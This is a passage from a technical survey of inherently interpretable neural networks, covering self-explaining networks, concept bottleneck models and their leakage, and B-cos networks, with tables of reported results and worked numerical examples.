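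If concept values like those of a 2 still give the answer 9 when combined with relevance scores for a 9, then a SENN's relevance scores probably carry much of the information about the class. The design allows this, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately used a larger network for the scores than for the concepts. On CIFAR-10, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, while the network for the scores has five, with 64 to 512 filters. In the extreme case, a single concept could always equal 1, and the scores would then be the logits of an ordinary classifier. The reconstruction term and the stability penalty both discourage this extreme, but they don't rule out milder versions.

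One possible remedy is to make the concepts stable too, which Zheng and colleagues suggest doing by adding a stability condition for $h$ or including altered images in training. Another is to make the concepts easier to name. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue in *Q-SENN* (2023) that the original SENN was not accurate enough for datasets more complex than MNIST. Their version uses a sparse final layer with weights restricted to a few values, so that each class depends on a small number of features. They then use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to match these features to human concepts automatically. This reduces the work of labelling, but the quality of the names depends on CLIP.

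#### Using raw inputs as the concepts

The simplest way to avoid unclear concepts is to use the inputs as concepts instead of learning them. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) did this in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* because they considered explanations through learned concepts "often dubious". Their SENN decides which base station a phone should connect to or disconnect from. Its 13 inputs, such as signal quality and the number of users at each station, already have clear meanings.

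They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, to train the SENN and a standard network of about the same size in a simulator with three phones and three base stations. Over 15 test episodes, the SENN had a mean return of 1.805 and the standard network 1.803. The medians were 1.807 and 1.890. Results varied by 0.2 or more between episodes, so neither network was clearly better. The best conventional rule scored 1.428. Returns fell as the researchers strengthened the penalty for unstable explanations.

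Nowosadko and colleagues also addressed the problem of showing only the winning class. They define an input feature's sway score as its contribution to the chosen action minus its largest contribution to any other action. In the digit example, the horizontal bar would have a sway score of only 0.4. With more than two actions, the largest other contribution may come from a different action for each feature, so the scores need not add up to the chosen action's margin over any single alternative.

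### A linear model for every row of a table

Tables of measurements suit this approach because their columns usually have names. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) introduced a network (IMN) that takes one row of a table and produces the weights of a linear model for that row. It is essentially a SENN with raw features as concepts and no stability penalty. Training instead penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. A feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

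Kadra and colleagues compared IMN with TabResNet, a standard network with the same architecture and capacity, on 35 classification datasets, tuning every method separately. They found no statistically significant difference among IMN, TabResNet and CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. IMN ranked significantly higher than logistic regression and single decision trees. The table gives the AUC for some of the datasets.

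| Dataset | Logistic regression | TabResNet | CatBoost | IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (credit-g) | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.863 |
| Income (adult) | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.913 |
| Particle physics (higgs) | 0.681 | 0.817 | 0.808 | 0.817 |
| Jungle chess | 0.800 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| Albert | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.786 | 0.754 |

TabResNet scored higher than IMN on 16 datasets and lower on 9, but the gap never exceeded 0.02. This comparison is much better evidence than SENN's original ones because it covers many datasets and includes a matched baseline. On jungle chess, a single linear model does far worse than one whose weights can change from row to row.

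The explanations are also fast. On the income data, IMN took 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took over nine minutes to explain TabResNet.

A linear model that is exact for one point may describe the surrounding data poorly. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, IMN classified every point correctly. When Kadra and colleagues applied each point's linear model to its 10 nearest neighbours from each class, the models classified 84% of those neighbours correctly. With 200 neighbours, the figure was 77%. The weights show how the network scored a point, but they are only a rough guide to how the score would change if the point moved.

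On artificial data designed for testing explanations, IMN's faithfulness score was 0.987 when the true relationship was linear, slightly above Kernel SHAP's 0.981. When the relationship was nonlinear, IMN scored 0.621 and Kernel SHAP 0.970. Kernel SHAP was explaining a different network, TabResNet, but the scores still suggest that building an explanation into a network does not make the explanation better by every measure.

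Kadra and colleagues also attached IMN's final layer to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 87.49% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.76% for the ordinary ResNet-50, a difference within the variation between runs. The explanation assigns a weight to every pixel, so it has the problem that led Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to use concepts.

#### Adding weights that hold for the whole dataset

IMN and SENN explain one prediction at a time, and neither has a fixed set of weights that summarises the model. Xu, Negri and Roth (2026), in *NIMO*, keep such weights and let a network adjust them for each input:

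$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j x_j \beta_j \big(1 + g_j(x_{-j})\big), \qquad g_j(0) = 0$$

The $\beta_j$ are ordinary regression weights. The network $g_j$ corrects the weight of feature $j$ using every feature except $j$, written $x_{-j}$. NIMO standardises all features, so zero is the average value of each. When every feature is at its average, every correction is zero, and the slope of the output with respect to feature $j$ is exactly $\beta_j$.

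This exact meaning holds only at the average input. Xu and colleagues illustrate NIMO with artificial data in which the true contribution of the first feature is $3x_1(1 + \tanh(10x_2))$. The term $\tanh(10x_2)$ rises steeply from −1 to 1 around $x_2 = 0$. NIMO recovers both the weight of 3 and the correction. But if $x_2$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the corrected weight is below 0.11 or above 5.89 for 90% of inputs, and very few inputs have a weight near 3. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that slopes at the average can mislead for highly nonlinear functions, and argue that NIMO's structure avoids this. Their example suggests that readers still need to check how much the corrections vary.

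The corrected weight is not the complete slope for other inputs either, because feature $j$ also affects the corrections to the other weights. As in a SENN, the contributions add up exactly, but changing one feature can alter several of them.

Xu and colleagues measured prediction error on three artificial datasets, with 200 training examples each. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that sets some weights to zero. A neural additive model (NAM) adds the outputs of separate networks, one for each feature. LassoNet combines a linear model with a network that can use a feature only if the linear model also uses it.

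| Dataset | NIMO | LassoNet | IMN | Standard network | Lasso | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.137 | 1.109 | 3.164 | 3.427 |
| 10 features | 0.197 | 2.612 | 1.188 | 1.482 | 3.340 | 5.126 |
| 50 features | 0.380 | 1.738 | 6.308 | 13.718 | 13.122 | 16.543 |

NIMO's lead is large, but Xu and colleagues generated the data from formulas with NIMO's own structure. Results on real data were closer. All methods predicted the progression of diabetes about equally well. On Boston house prices, NIMO clearly beat Lasso and was about level with the other nonlinear methods. It did best on a dataset of 21,263 superconductors, where a standard network came close.

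NIMO does not let a feature influence its own correction, so it cannot learn $x^2$, the function that gives a SENN a misleading weight. When the target was the sum of three squared features plus noise, NIMO's error was 5.340, about the same as the 5.307 of Lasso, an ordinary linear model, while LassoNet's was 1.027. When Xu and colleagues added squares and products of the features as inputs, the errors of NIMO and Lasso both fell to 1.009.

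## Concept bottleneck models: predicting named concepts first

A SENN learns its concepts without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts in advance and label them in the training data. The network must predict these concepts before it predicts anything else. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for deep networks and tested it on bird species and knee X-rays.

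The model has two parts. A deep network $g$ turns the input $x$ into one value per concept, such as the probability that a bird has black wings. A small network $f$ then predicts the label from those values alone:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Koh and colleagues built these models by resizing one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that ties each unit to its concept's labels. For birds, $f$ is a single linear layer, so each species' logit is a weighted sum of concept values. These weights are the same for every image, unlike a SENN's. For knees, $f$ has three layers, so a person can read the concept values but not how the model combines them.

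### Correcting one concept

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo with its bill in shadow, and a model with three concepts has to choose between two species.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for black-billed cuckoo | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.2 | −3 | 4 |
| Red ring around the eye | 0.4 | 3 | −1 |
| Brown back | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The logit is −0.6 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.5 for the black-billed cuckoo and 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 for the yellow-billed one, so the model wrongly predicts black-billed cuckoo. A user who notices yellow on the bill can change the first value to 1 without recognising the species. The logits then become −0.9 and 4.5, and the label changes to yellow-billed cuckoo.

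Such a correction shows how the model's prediction depends on a concept, but not whether the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which may help a model predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause it.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, and $f$ separately learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. In use, $f$ receives the predictions of $g$, which include errors absent from its training data. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training $g$ first and then training $f$ on its predictions. Joint training optimises both parts at once, with a weight λ on the concept loss relative to the label loss. The concept values can then shift in any way that helps predict the label.

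The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts. The knee dataset has 36,369 X-rays and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the table gives the root mean square error, where lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, birds | Error, knees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
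| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The network in the last row is the fairest baseline, because it had the same concept labels but no bottleneck. Compared with it, the joint model loses 3.7 points on birds and nothing measurable on knees. The bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the bird concepts correctly, but always answering "absent" would be right about 90% of the time, since only about one concept in ten is present in a typical bird.

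Named concepts can also make a model less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of scene for training, then swapped the scenes for testing. The standard network's accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 51.8% for the joint model. Species from many different scenes share a concept such as black wings, so the scene predicts the concept poorly.

### How much corrections help

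On the knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted values with the true ones reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best when all ten values were corrected, because its $f$ was trained on true values. In a joint model that gave the concept loss very little weight, however, corrections slightly increased the error.

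How much corrections help a bird classifier depends on which concepts the user corrects. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 if the user started with the model's least certain predictions. Some concepts can be corrected as a group, since one answer about wing colour settles several at once. Halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when the least certain came first.

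All these corrections were simulated using dataset labels instead of a person's input. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues also gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. They acknowledge that the results are optimistic because real users make mistakes and individual birds differ.

### Leakage

A concept value can carry information that the concept's name does not mention. Researchers call this leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with a model that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concept labels are useless for the task. But joint training could lead to values like these:

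| Animal in the image | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The label predictor only has to compare the two numbers. Every prediction is correct, but "it has fur and a tail" does not explain why the model chose "dog". A truthful correction can even cause an error. If a user sets the fur value to 1 to confirm that the dog has fur, it exceeds the tail value and the prediction changes to "cat".

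Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured leakage in an extreme case. Their model predicted whether MNIST digits were odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always absent, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability of "is a 4" still varied with how the digit looked, and the label predictor could use that variation.

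Training was sequential, so the concept network had never seen the odd and even labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training partly because it reduces leakage, but it evidently does not eliminate leakage.

Leakage is worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third.

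Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts whose true labels are least related to the class. If the predicted values of these concepts identify the class better than their true labels do, the model is leaking.

### What it costs to prevent leakage

The simplest remedy is to train the two parts independently and pass only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor, which then receives the same input for the cat and the dog above. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this reduces accuracy, and that the loss can be large if the concept set is incomplete. For *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained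 model was 47.6% accurate, compared with 73.3% for one that also had 500 unlabelled units.

Yes-or-no values are not completely safe either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more information about MNIST digits than one might expect.

Havasi and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy in two ways. Their model predicts the concepts one after another, each based partly on the earlier ones, so it can learn that fur and scales do not occur together. They also added a side channel, a small set of extra yes-or-no concepts that the network learns without labels. They report that accuracy rose without making corrections less effective.

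The side channel makes the explanation incomplete, because its concepts have no names. Users can leave it out when they need a full explanation, but they then lose the information it supplied. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes side channels as sacrificing both interpretability and the ability to correct concepts. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out one reason corrections can fail, which is that a side channel may carry its own version of the concept the user is correcting.

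Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping, since real concept sets are seldom complete. He trained the model with 500 extra units to predict well even when every named concept is set to its true value, and corrections then worked well. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in this model with those in the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as the 4.5 that matched between two independent models trained from different random starting points.

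The named concepts therefore seem to keep their usual role in this model. But the extra units probably produce most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and a user who reads only the named concepts cannot see what those units contributed.

### Where the concept labels come from

Someone has to label every concept in the training images, though not in new ones. Radiologists had already graded the knee X-rays for 18 features, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were too rare to learn. For the bird images, non-expert crowdworkers had labelled 312 attributes. They often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues used majority votes.

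Later models automate this work. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests several of them. Label-free CBM gets concepts relevant to each task from a language model and uses CLIP to connect them to an image network. VLG-CBM also gets its concepts from a language model, but uses an object detector to label them in the images. Language models sometimes produce concepts that an image cannot show, such as "warm to the touch" for a dataset of skin lesions.

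More seriously, VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to a standard network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Labelling every concept across all images removed this shortcut, and accuracy fell substantially.

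### Why the number of concepts matters

Even without such a shortcut, a large concept set can restore accuracy regardless of what the concepts mean. ResNet-50 classifies an image from 2,048 numbers. If a linear concept layer computes 2,048 different weighted sums of those numbers, the final layer can usually recover the original numbers and reproduce the logits. The resulting explanation would also list thousands of small contributions, too many for a person to read.

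De Santis and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of contributing concepts. For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute size of their contributions and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three, because the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10. They then average the counts over all images and classes. The class the model predicts may need more concepts than this average.

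### Concepts from the network's own features

De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from a trained network instead of a list written beforehand. They build it in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the network's internal features from a set of units, only a few of which are active for any image. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable thing.
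2. GPT-4.1 looks at images that activate a unit strongly and images that do not, and proposes a name for the difference.
3. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each concept as showing it or not.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a linear layer with few nonzero weights predicts the class from the concept values.

The third step is needed because a name is only a guess about what a unit responds to. An earlier model, *Discover-then-Name* (2024), also uses a sparse autoencoder, but it works only with CLIP and uses the autoencoder's units directly as concepts.

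The table shows accuracy with an average of five contributing concepts. The last column averages the ImageNet results for six settings between 5 and 30 concepts.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet | ImageNet, 5–30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM, concepts labelled across all images | 69.12% | 64.55% | – | – |
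| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP transformer | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% | 69.98% |

M-CBM uses the standard network's frozen features, so the first two rows are closely comparable. With five concepts per decision, M-CBM is 4.0 points less accurate than the standard network on ImageNet. Label-free CBM gains almost seven points when allowed more concepts, so an accuracy figure for such a model means little without the number of concepts.

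M-CBM's explanations are short enough to check. Its ImageNet version distinguishes a modem from a radio mainly by indicator lights and control knobs. In another case, M-CBM misclassified a skin lesion after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", a sign of a common skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

We can be less sure that the concepts are labelled correctly than of how the model combines them to make a prediction. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels for bird attributes with human labels, and the two agreed in 69% of cases when GPT-4.1 was given 25 images at a time. Agreement rose to 74% with one image at a time, but labelling ImageNet this way would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

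Random words are again a useful control. On birds, M-CBM's real concepts gave better accuracy than random words when the model used three to five concepts per decision. With ten or more, accuracy was similar, so high accuracy at that setting is not evidence that the concepts match their names. Even with few concepts, random words did much better than chance. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the step from image to concept remains a black box, and that a concept may rest on a spurious correlation in the training images.

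## B-cos networks: a deep network that sums up as one linear map

Concept bottleneck models leave the step from image to concepts opaque. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic unit that every layer uses. For any image, all the layers of a B-cos network combine into one matrix, which multiplies the pixel values to give the logits. The explanation therefore covers every step from pixels to logits and needs no concept labels.

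### A unit that responds to direction

For inputs $x$ and weights $w$, the weighted sum that an ordinary unit computes equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights and 0 if the two are at right angles. A B-cos unit rescales its weights to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine:

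$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^{\top} x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

With B = 1, the unit is linear. A larger B shrinks the output further when the input is poorly aligned with the weights. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the unit receives two inputs, each of length 5.

| Input | Cosine | Output at B = 1 | Output at B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), well aligned | 0.96 | 4.80 | 4.61 |
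| (5, 0), poorly aligned | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.80 |

The well-aligned input produces 1.6 times as much output as the other at B = 1 and about 2.6 times as much at B = 2. An input of length 5 produces an output of 5 if it points exactly along the weights, and a smaller output otherwise.

### How the layers collapse into one matrix

Once the input is fixed, the cosine is a constant that we can multiply into the weights. For the input (5, 0) at B = 2, the unit behaves like a linear unit with weights 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which gives 0.36 × 5 + 0.48 × 0 = 1.8. For the input (4, 3), the effective weights are (0.576, 0.768), and each component of the input contributes 2.304 to the output.

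A layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix of effective weights. The next layer multiplies the result by another matrix, and a product of matrices is itself a matrix. If $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$, a network with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x) = \widetilde{W}_L(a_L) \cdots \widetilde{W}_2(a_2)\, \widetilde{W}_1(x)\, x = W(x)\, x$$

Each class has one row in $W(x)$. Multiplying a pixel's colour values by the matching entries of that row gives the pixel's contribution, and these contributions add up exactly to the class's logit. As with a BagNet, subtracting one class's contribution map from another's shows which pixels made one class score higher than the other.

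The sum is exact only if the layers add no constants, known as biases. Ordinary networks add them throughout, including in the normalisation layers that keep training stable. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, kept biases in some small networks to see how much they mattered. In several of these networks, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two leading classes, which a map of pixel contributions would have missed. The convolutional B-cos networks therefore have no biases inside their layers. The vision transformers still add a learned vector to each token to mark its position, so part of their logits comes from these vectors and not from the image.

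### Why the matrix should resemble the image

An exact matrix is not much of an explanation by itself. ReLU networks without biases also have one, but people usually can't interpret it.

Böhle and colleagues argue that, because each unit's output is limited, a B-cos network reaches its highest possible output only if every unit is aligned with its input. Training rewards a high logit for the correct class, so it should push the weights in every layer towards patterns typical of that class. To strengthen this effect, they replaced the softmax with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the network's class probabilities need not add up to one.

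A single unit that separates two clusters of points illustrates the argument. At B = 1, the best weights for recognising one cluster depend on where the other lies. At a high B, they point at that cluster regardless of the other's position.

In the usual colour encoding, a black pixel is three zeros and can't contribute to a weighted sum, so B-cos networks also receive three channels with the inverted values (one minus red, one minus green and one minus blue). With six channels, a row of $W(x)$ can also be drawn as a colour picture, which looks like the object for well-recognised images.

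The same three researchers had already used alignment in CoDA networks, which they introduced in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). Like B-cos networks, CoDA networks reduce to one matrix per input. They matched common VGG and ResNet models on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. But CoDA networks need a specially designed architecture, while B-cos units can replace the linear units in an existing one.

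A higher B improves the maps but lowers accuracy. In a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.8% at B = 1.25, 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. The ImageNet networks use B = 2.

### Accuracy from scratch and after conversion

The first B-cos networks had to learn from scratch. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, found a way to convert networks that others had already trained:

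1. They split each first-layer weight between a colour channel and its inverted copy, which leaves the network's output unchanged.
2. They set all biases to zero and B to 2, which does change the output.
3. They trained the network further on its original task so that it could adapt.

The table compares top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-Ti, ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers of increasing size, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

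| Network | Standard | B-cos, from scratch | B-cos, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, simple recipe | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 76.6% | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, newer recipe | 82.5% | 77.5% | – |
| ViT-Ti | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-S | 74.4% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
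| ViT-L | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

With the simple recipe, a B-cos ResNet-50 is only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. BagNet-33 is 9.4 points less accurate. The B-cos network and the published baseline were trained under fairly similar conditions, since both followed the same default schedule. For the vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues trained the baselines themselves in the same way as the B-cos versions. Small transformers lose a lot of accuracy with B-cos, while large ones lose little. The gap is also wider for networks with carefully tuned recipes, such as ConvNeXt, perhaps because nobody has tuned a recipe as thoroughly for B-cos.

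Böhle and colleagues also compared B-cos networks with standard networks trained without biases, and the B-cos ResNet-50 led by 2.4 points. This helps separate the effect of the B-cos units from the effect of removing biases, but someone choosing between the two designs would be comparing B-cos with a standard network that has biases.

Converted networks were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster, across the twelve networks tested. The speedup excludes the time spent training the original networks. Five converted networks also outperformed the standard networks they came from, but they had received up to 90 more passes through the training data, so the improvement may be due to the extra training rather than the conversion.

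Conversion worked least well for the ResNet-50 trained with the newer recipe, reducing its accuracy by 3.6 points, from 80.9% to 77.3%. Arya and colleagues count this as a gain of 1.4 points because they compare it with a B-cos network trained with the simple recipe, which reached 75.9%. A long training run from scratch had already reached 79.5%.

B-cos units also take longer to compute. In the original implementation, they increased training and prediction time by up to 60%.

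### Finding one image among nine

To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and gave the grid to the network. For each of the nine classes, they measured what share of the positive evidence lay on the image of that class. A map that spread its evidence evenly would score 11%.

The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on a standard ResNet-50. For transformers, the researchers used 2 × 2 grids, where an even spread would score 25%. The B-cos ViT-B scored 74.6%, and a version that begins with four convolutional layers scored 86.5%.

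Removing the biases was essential. When Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-18, it scored 47.2% with its biases and 87.6% without them, while its classification accuracy stayed almost the same.

The grid test assumes that evidence for a class should come only from the image of that class. If a network drew some evidence for "tabby cat" from a neighbouring photograph of a fox, a faithful map would show this and score lower, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. The grids also contain only images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. A high score shows that the maps point to the right region, but not that they predict what would happen if that region changed.

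### What the exact sum does not predict

The unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) shows the problem. For the input (4, 3) at B = 2, its output is 4.61, and each component of the input contributes 2.30. Setting the second component to zero lowers the output by 3.17, to 1.44, which is more than the 2.30 it contributed. The drop is larger because (4, 0) is less well aligned with the weights, so the first component's effective weight shrinks too.

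The effective weights can mispredict the effect of even a tiny change to the input. For the input (5, 0), the second component has an effective weight of 0.48, so raising that component from 0 to 0.1 should add 0.048 to the output, but it adds 0.097. The error arises because a B-cos matrix is computed with the cosines held fixed, although they also depend on the input. A ReLU network without biases avoids this problem because its matrix is the gradient. SENN's stability penalty measures this mismatch between weights and slopes.

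The B-cos map is not the only one whose contributions add up exactly to the output. If we multiply each input of (4, 3) by the true slope of the output, we get 1.66 and 2.95, which also add up to 4.61. The same is true of the whole networks in the 2022 paper, which have no normalisation layers. Since both maps are exact, the case for the B-cos map rests on alignment and on tests such as the grid. Böhle and colleagues tested the slope-based map, under the name Input×Gradient, and found that it located images less well than their own.

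In a deep B-cos network, changing one pixel can alter the entries of $W(x)$ for every other pixel, which a BagNet rules out for distant patches. The B-cos map therefore shows how much each pixel contributed to the output given the rest of the image. How the network arrived at the weights is as opaque as in an ordinary network.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes an explanation that produces the same outputs as a model from one whose internal steps match the model's. $W(x)$ reproduces the network's logits for one image, but it merges all the layers into a single step. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which extends the design to image generation, describes such a matrix as a summary of the model's behaviour "at a given point".

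*FaCT* (2025) recovers some of the intermediate steps. It inserts sparse autoencoders between B-cos layers to extract concepts, then traces contributions from the pixels to each concept and from the concepts to the output.

### Deleting words from a text

Experiments can partly settle whether the maps predict the effect of a change, and language models allow a direct test. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, a pretrained language model, into a B-cos network while training it to classify texts. They used B = 1.5 and attributed each prediction to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. Accuracy was about one point lower than with ordinary training on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points lower on film reviews.

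They then masked between 10% and 90% of the text, starting with the tokens that had the largest contributions, and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability (a larger drop is better).

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Best post-hoc method, same B-cos model | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |

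The second row is the fairest comparison because its explanations are for the same model. The B-cos map was ahead on all three datasets, so its ranking of tokens is a good guide to the effect of masking them, although a token's contribution need not equal that effect in size. However, masking produces unnatural texts.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a version of the grid test that joins texts of different classes and involves no masking. They describe the B-cos maps as consistently more faithful than post-hoc methods. On film reviews, however, a post-hoc method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher than B-cos in this test (71.3 against 70.3).

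### Graphs, where the matrix carries part of the answer

In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) applied the design to graph neural networks, which represent objects such as molecules as nodes joined by edges. Each layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours. Addition is linear, so the whole network still reduces to one matrix.

On two sets of real molecules, the B-cos version had a lower F1 score than the standard network, 0.72 against 0.80 on one and 0.73 against 0.79 on the other. F1 combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. On digits drawn as graphs, the B-cos version did better. Where the researchers knew which nodes determined the class, the B-cos maps identified them more accurately than two post-hoc methods and another interpretable design did.

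Groß and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison measures plausibility, and say that the design itself guarantees faithfulness because the contributions add up exactly. But exact addition can guarantee little, as one of their own datasets shows. The task is to identify two halogen atoms on a benzene ring and their relative positions, which are encoded only in the edges. The map assigns contributions to nodes and their features, while the edges affect the prediction through the matrix. A reader can therefore see that the network used the right atoms, but not how it recognised their arrangement.

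### Exact maps that are hard to read

Böhle and colleagues found that some of their ImageNet networks used the border of the image to raise the logits of all classes, then used the object to lower the logits of the wrong ones. The maps showed this accurately, so they highlighted the border of every image. Changing the training targets so that the wrong classes' logits only had to be close to zero made the networks use the object as positive evidence again. Alignment alone therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible map, because the training objective also matters.

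In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) consider standard B-cos maps unsuitable for clinical use because severe grid patterns cover them. Two of the researchers had previously worked on B-cosification. The patterns come from layers that move across the image two pixels at a time and so sample it too coarsely, which distorts $W(x)$ and therefore the map. Filtering out fine detail before each such step removed the grid.

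On X-rays with and without pneumonia, a B-cos ResNet-50 was 80.5% accurate without the filters and about 79 to 80% accurate with them, compared with 83.5% for the standard network. Without the filters, though, it detected 74.8% of the pneumonia cases, while the standard network detected only 50.6%. The filters made the maps cleaner and easier to look at, and roughly doubled their overlap with the regions radiologists had marked, from 4.7% to about 10%. But the share of positive evidence inside those regions fell slightly, from 24% to between 20% and 21%, so most of it still lay outside the marked disease.

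## Deep k-nearest neighbours: checking every layer against the training data

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) explains a prediction through the training data, whereas BagNets, SENNs and B-cos networks give each patch, concept or pixel of the input a share of the logit. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the last step of an ordinary trained network with a vote among the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to the new input's. They wanted the vote to make predictions interpretable, expose inputs unlike anything in the training data, and resist deliberate attacks.

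### A vote among training examples

The k-nearest-neighbour rule classifies an input by finding the *k* training examples closest to it and predicting their most common label. If *k* is 5 and the closest images show the digits 4, 4, 4, 9 and 9, the rule predicts 4. It has no weights to train, but someone has to choose *k* and a way to measure distance.

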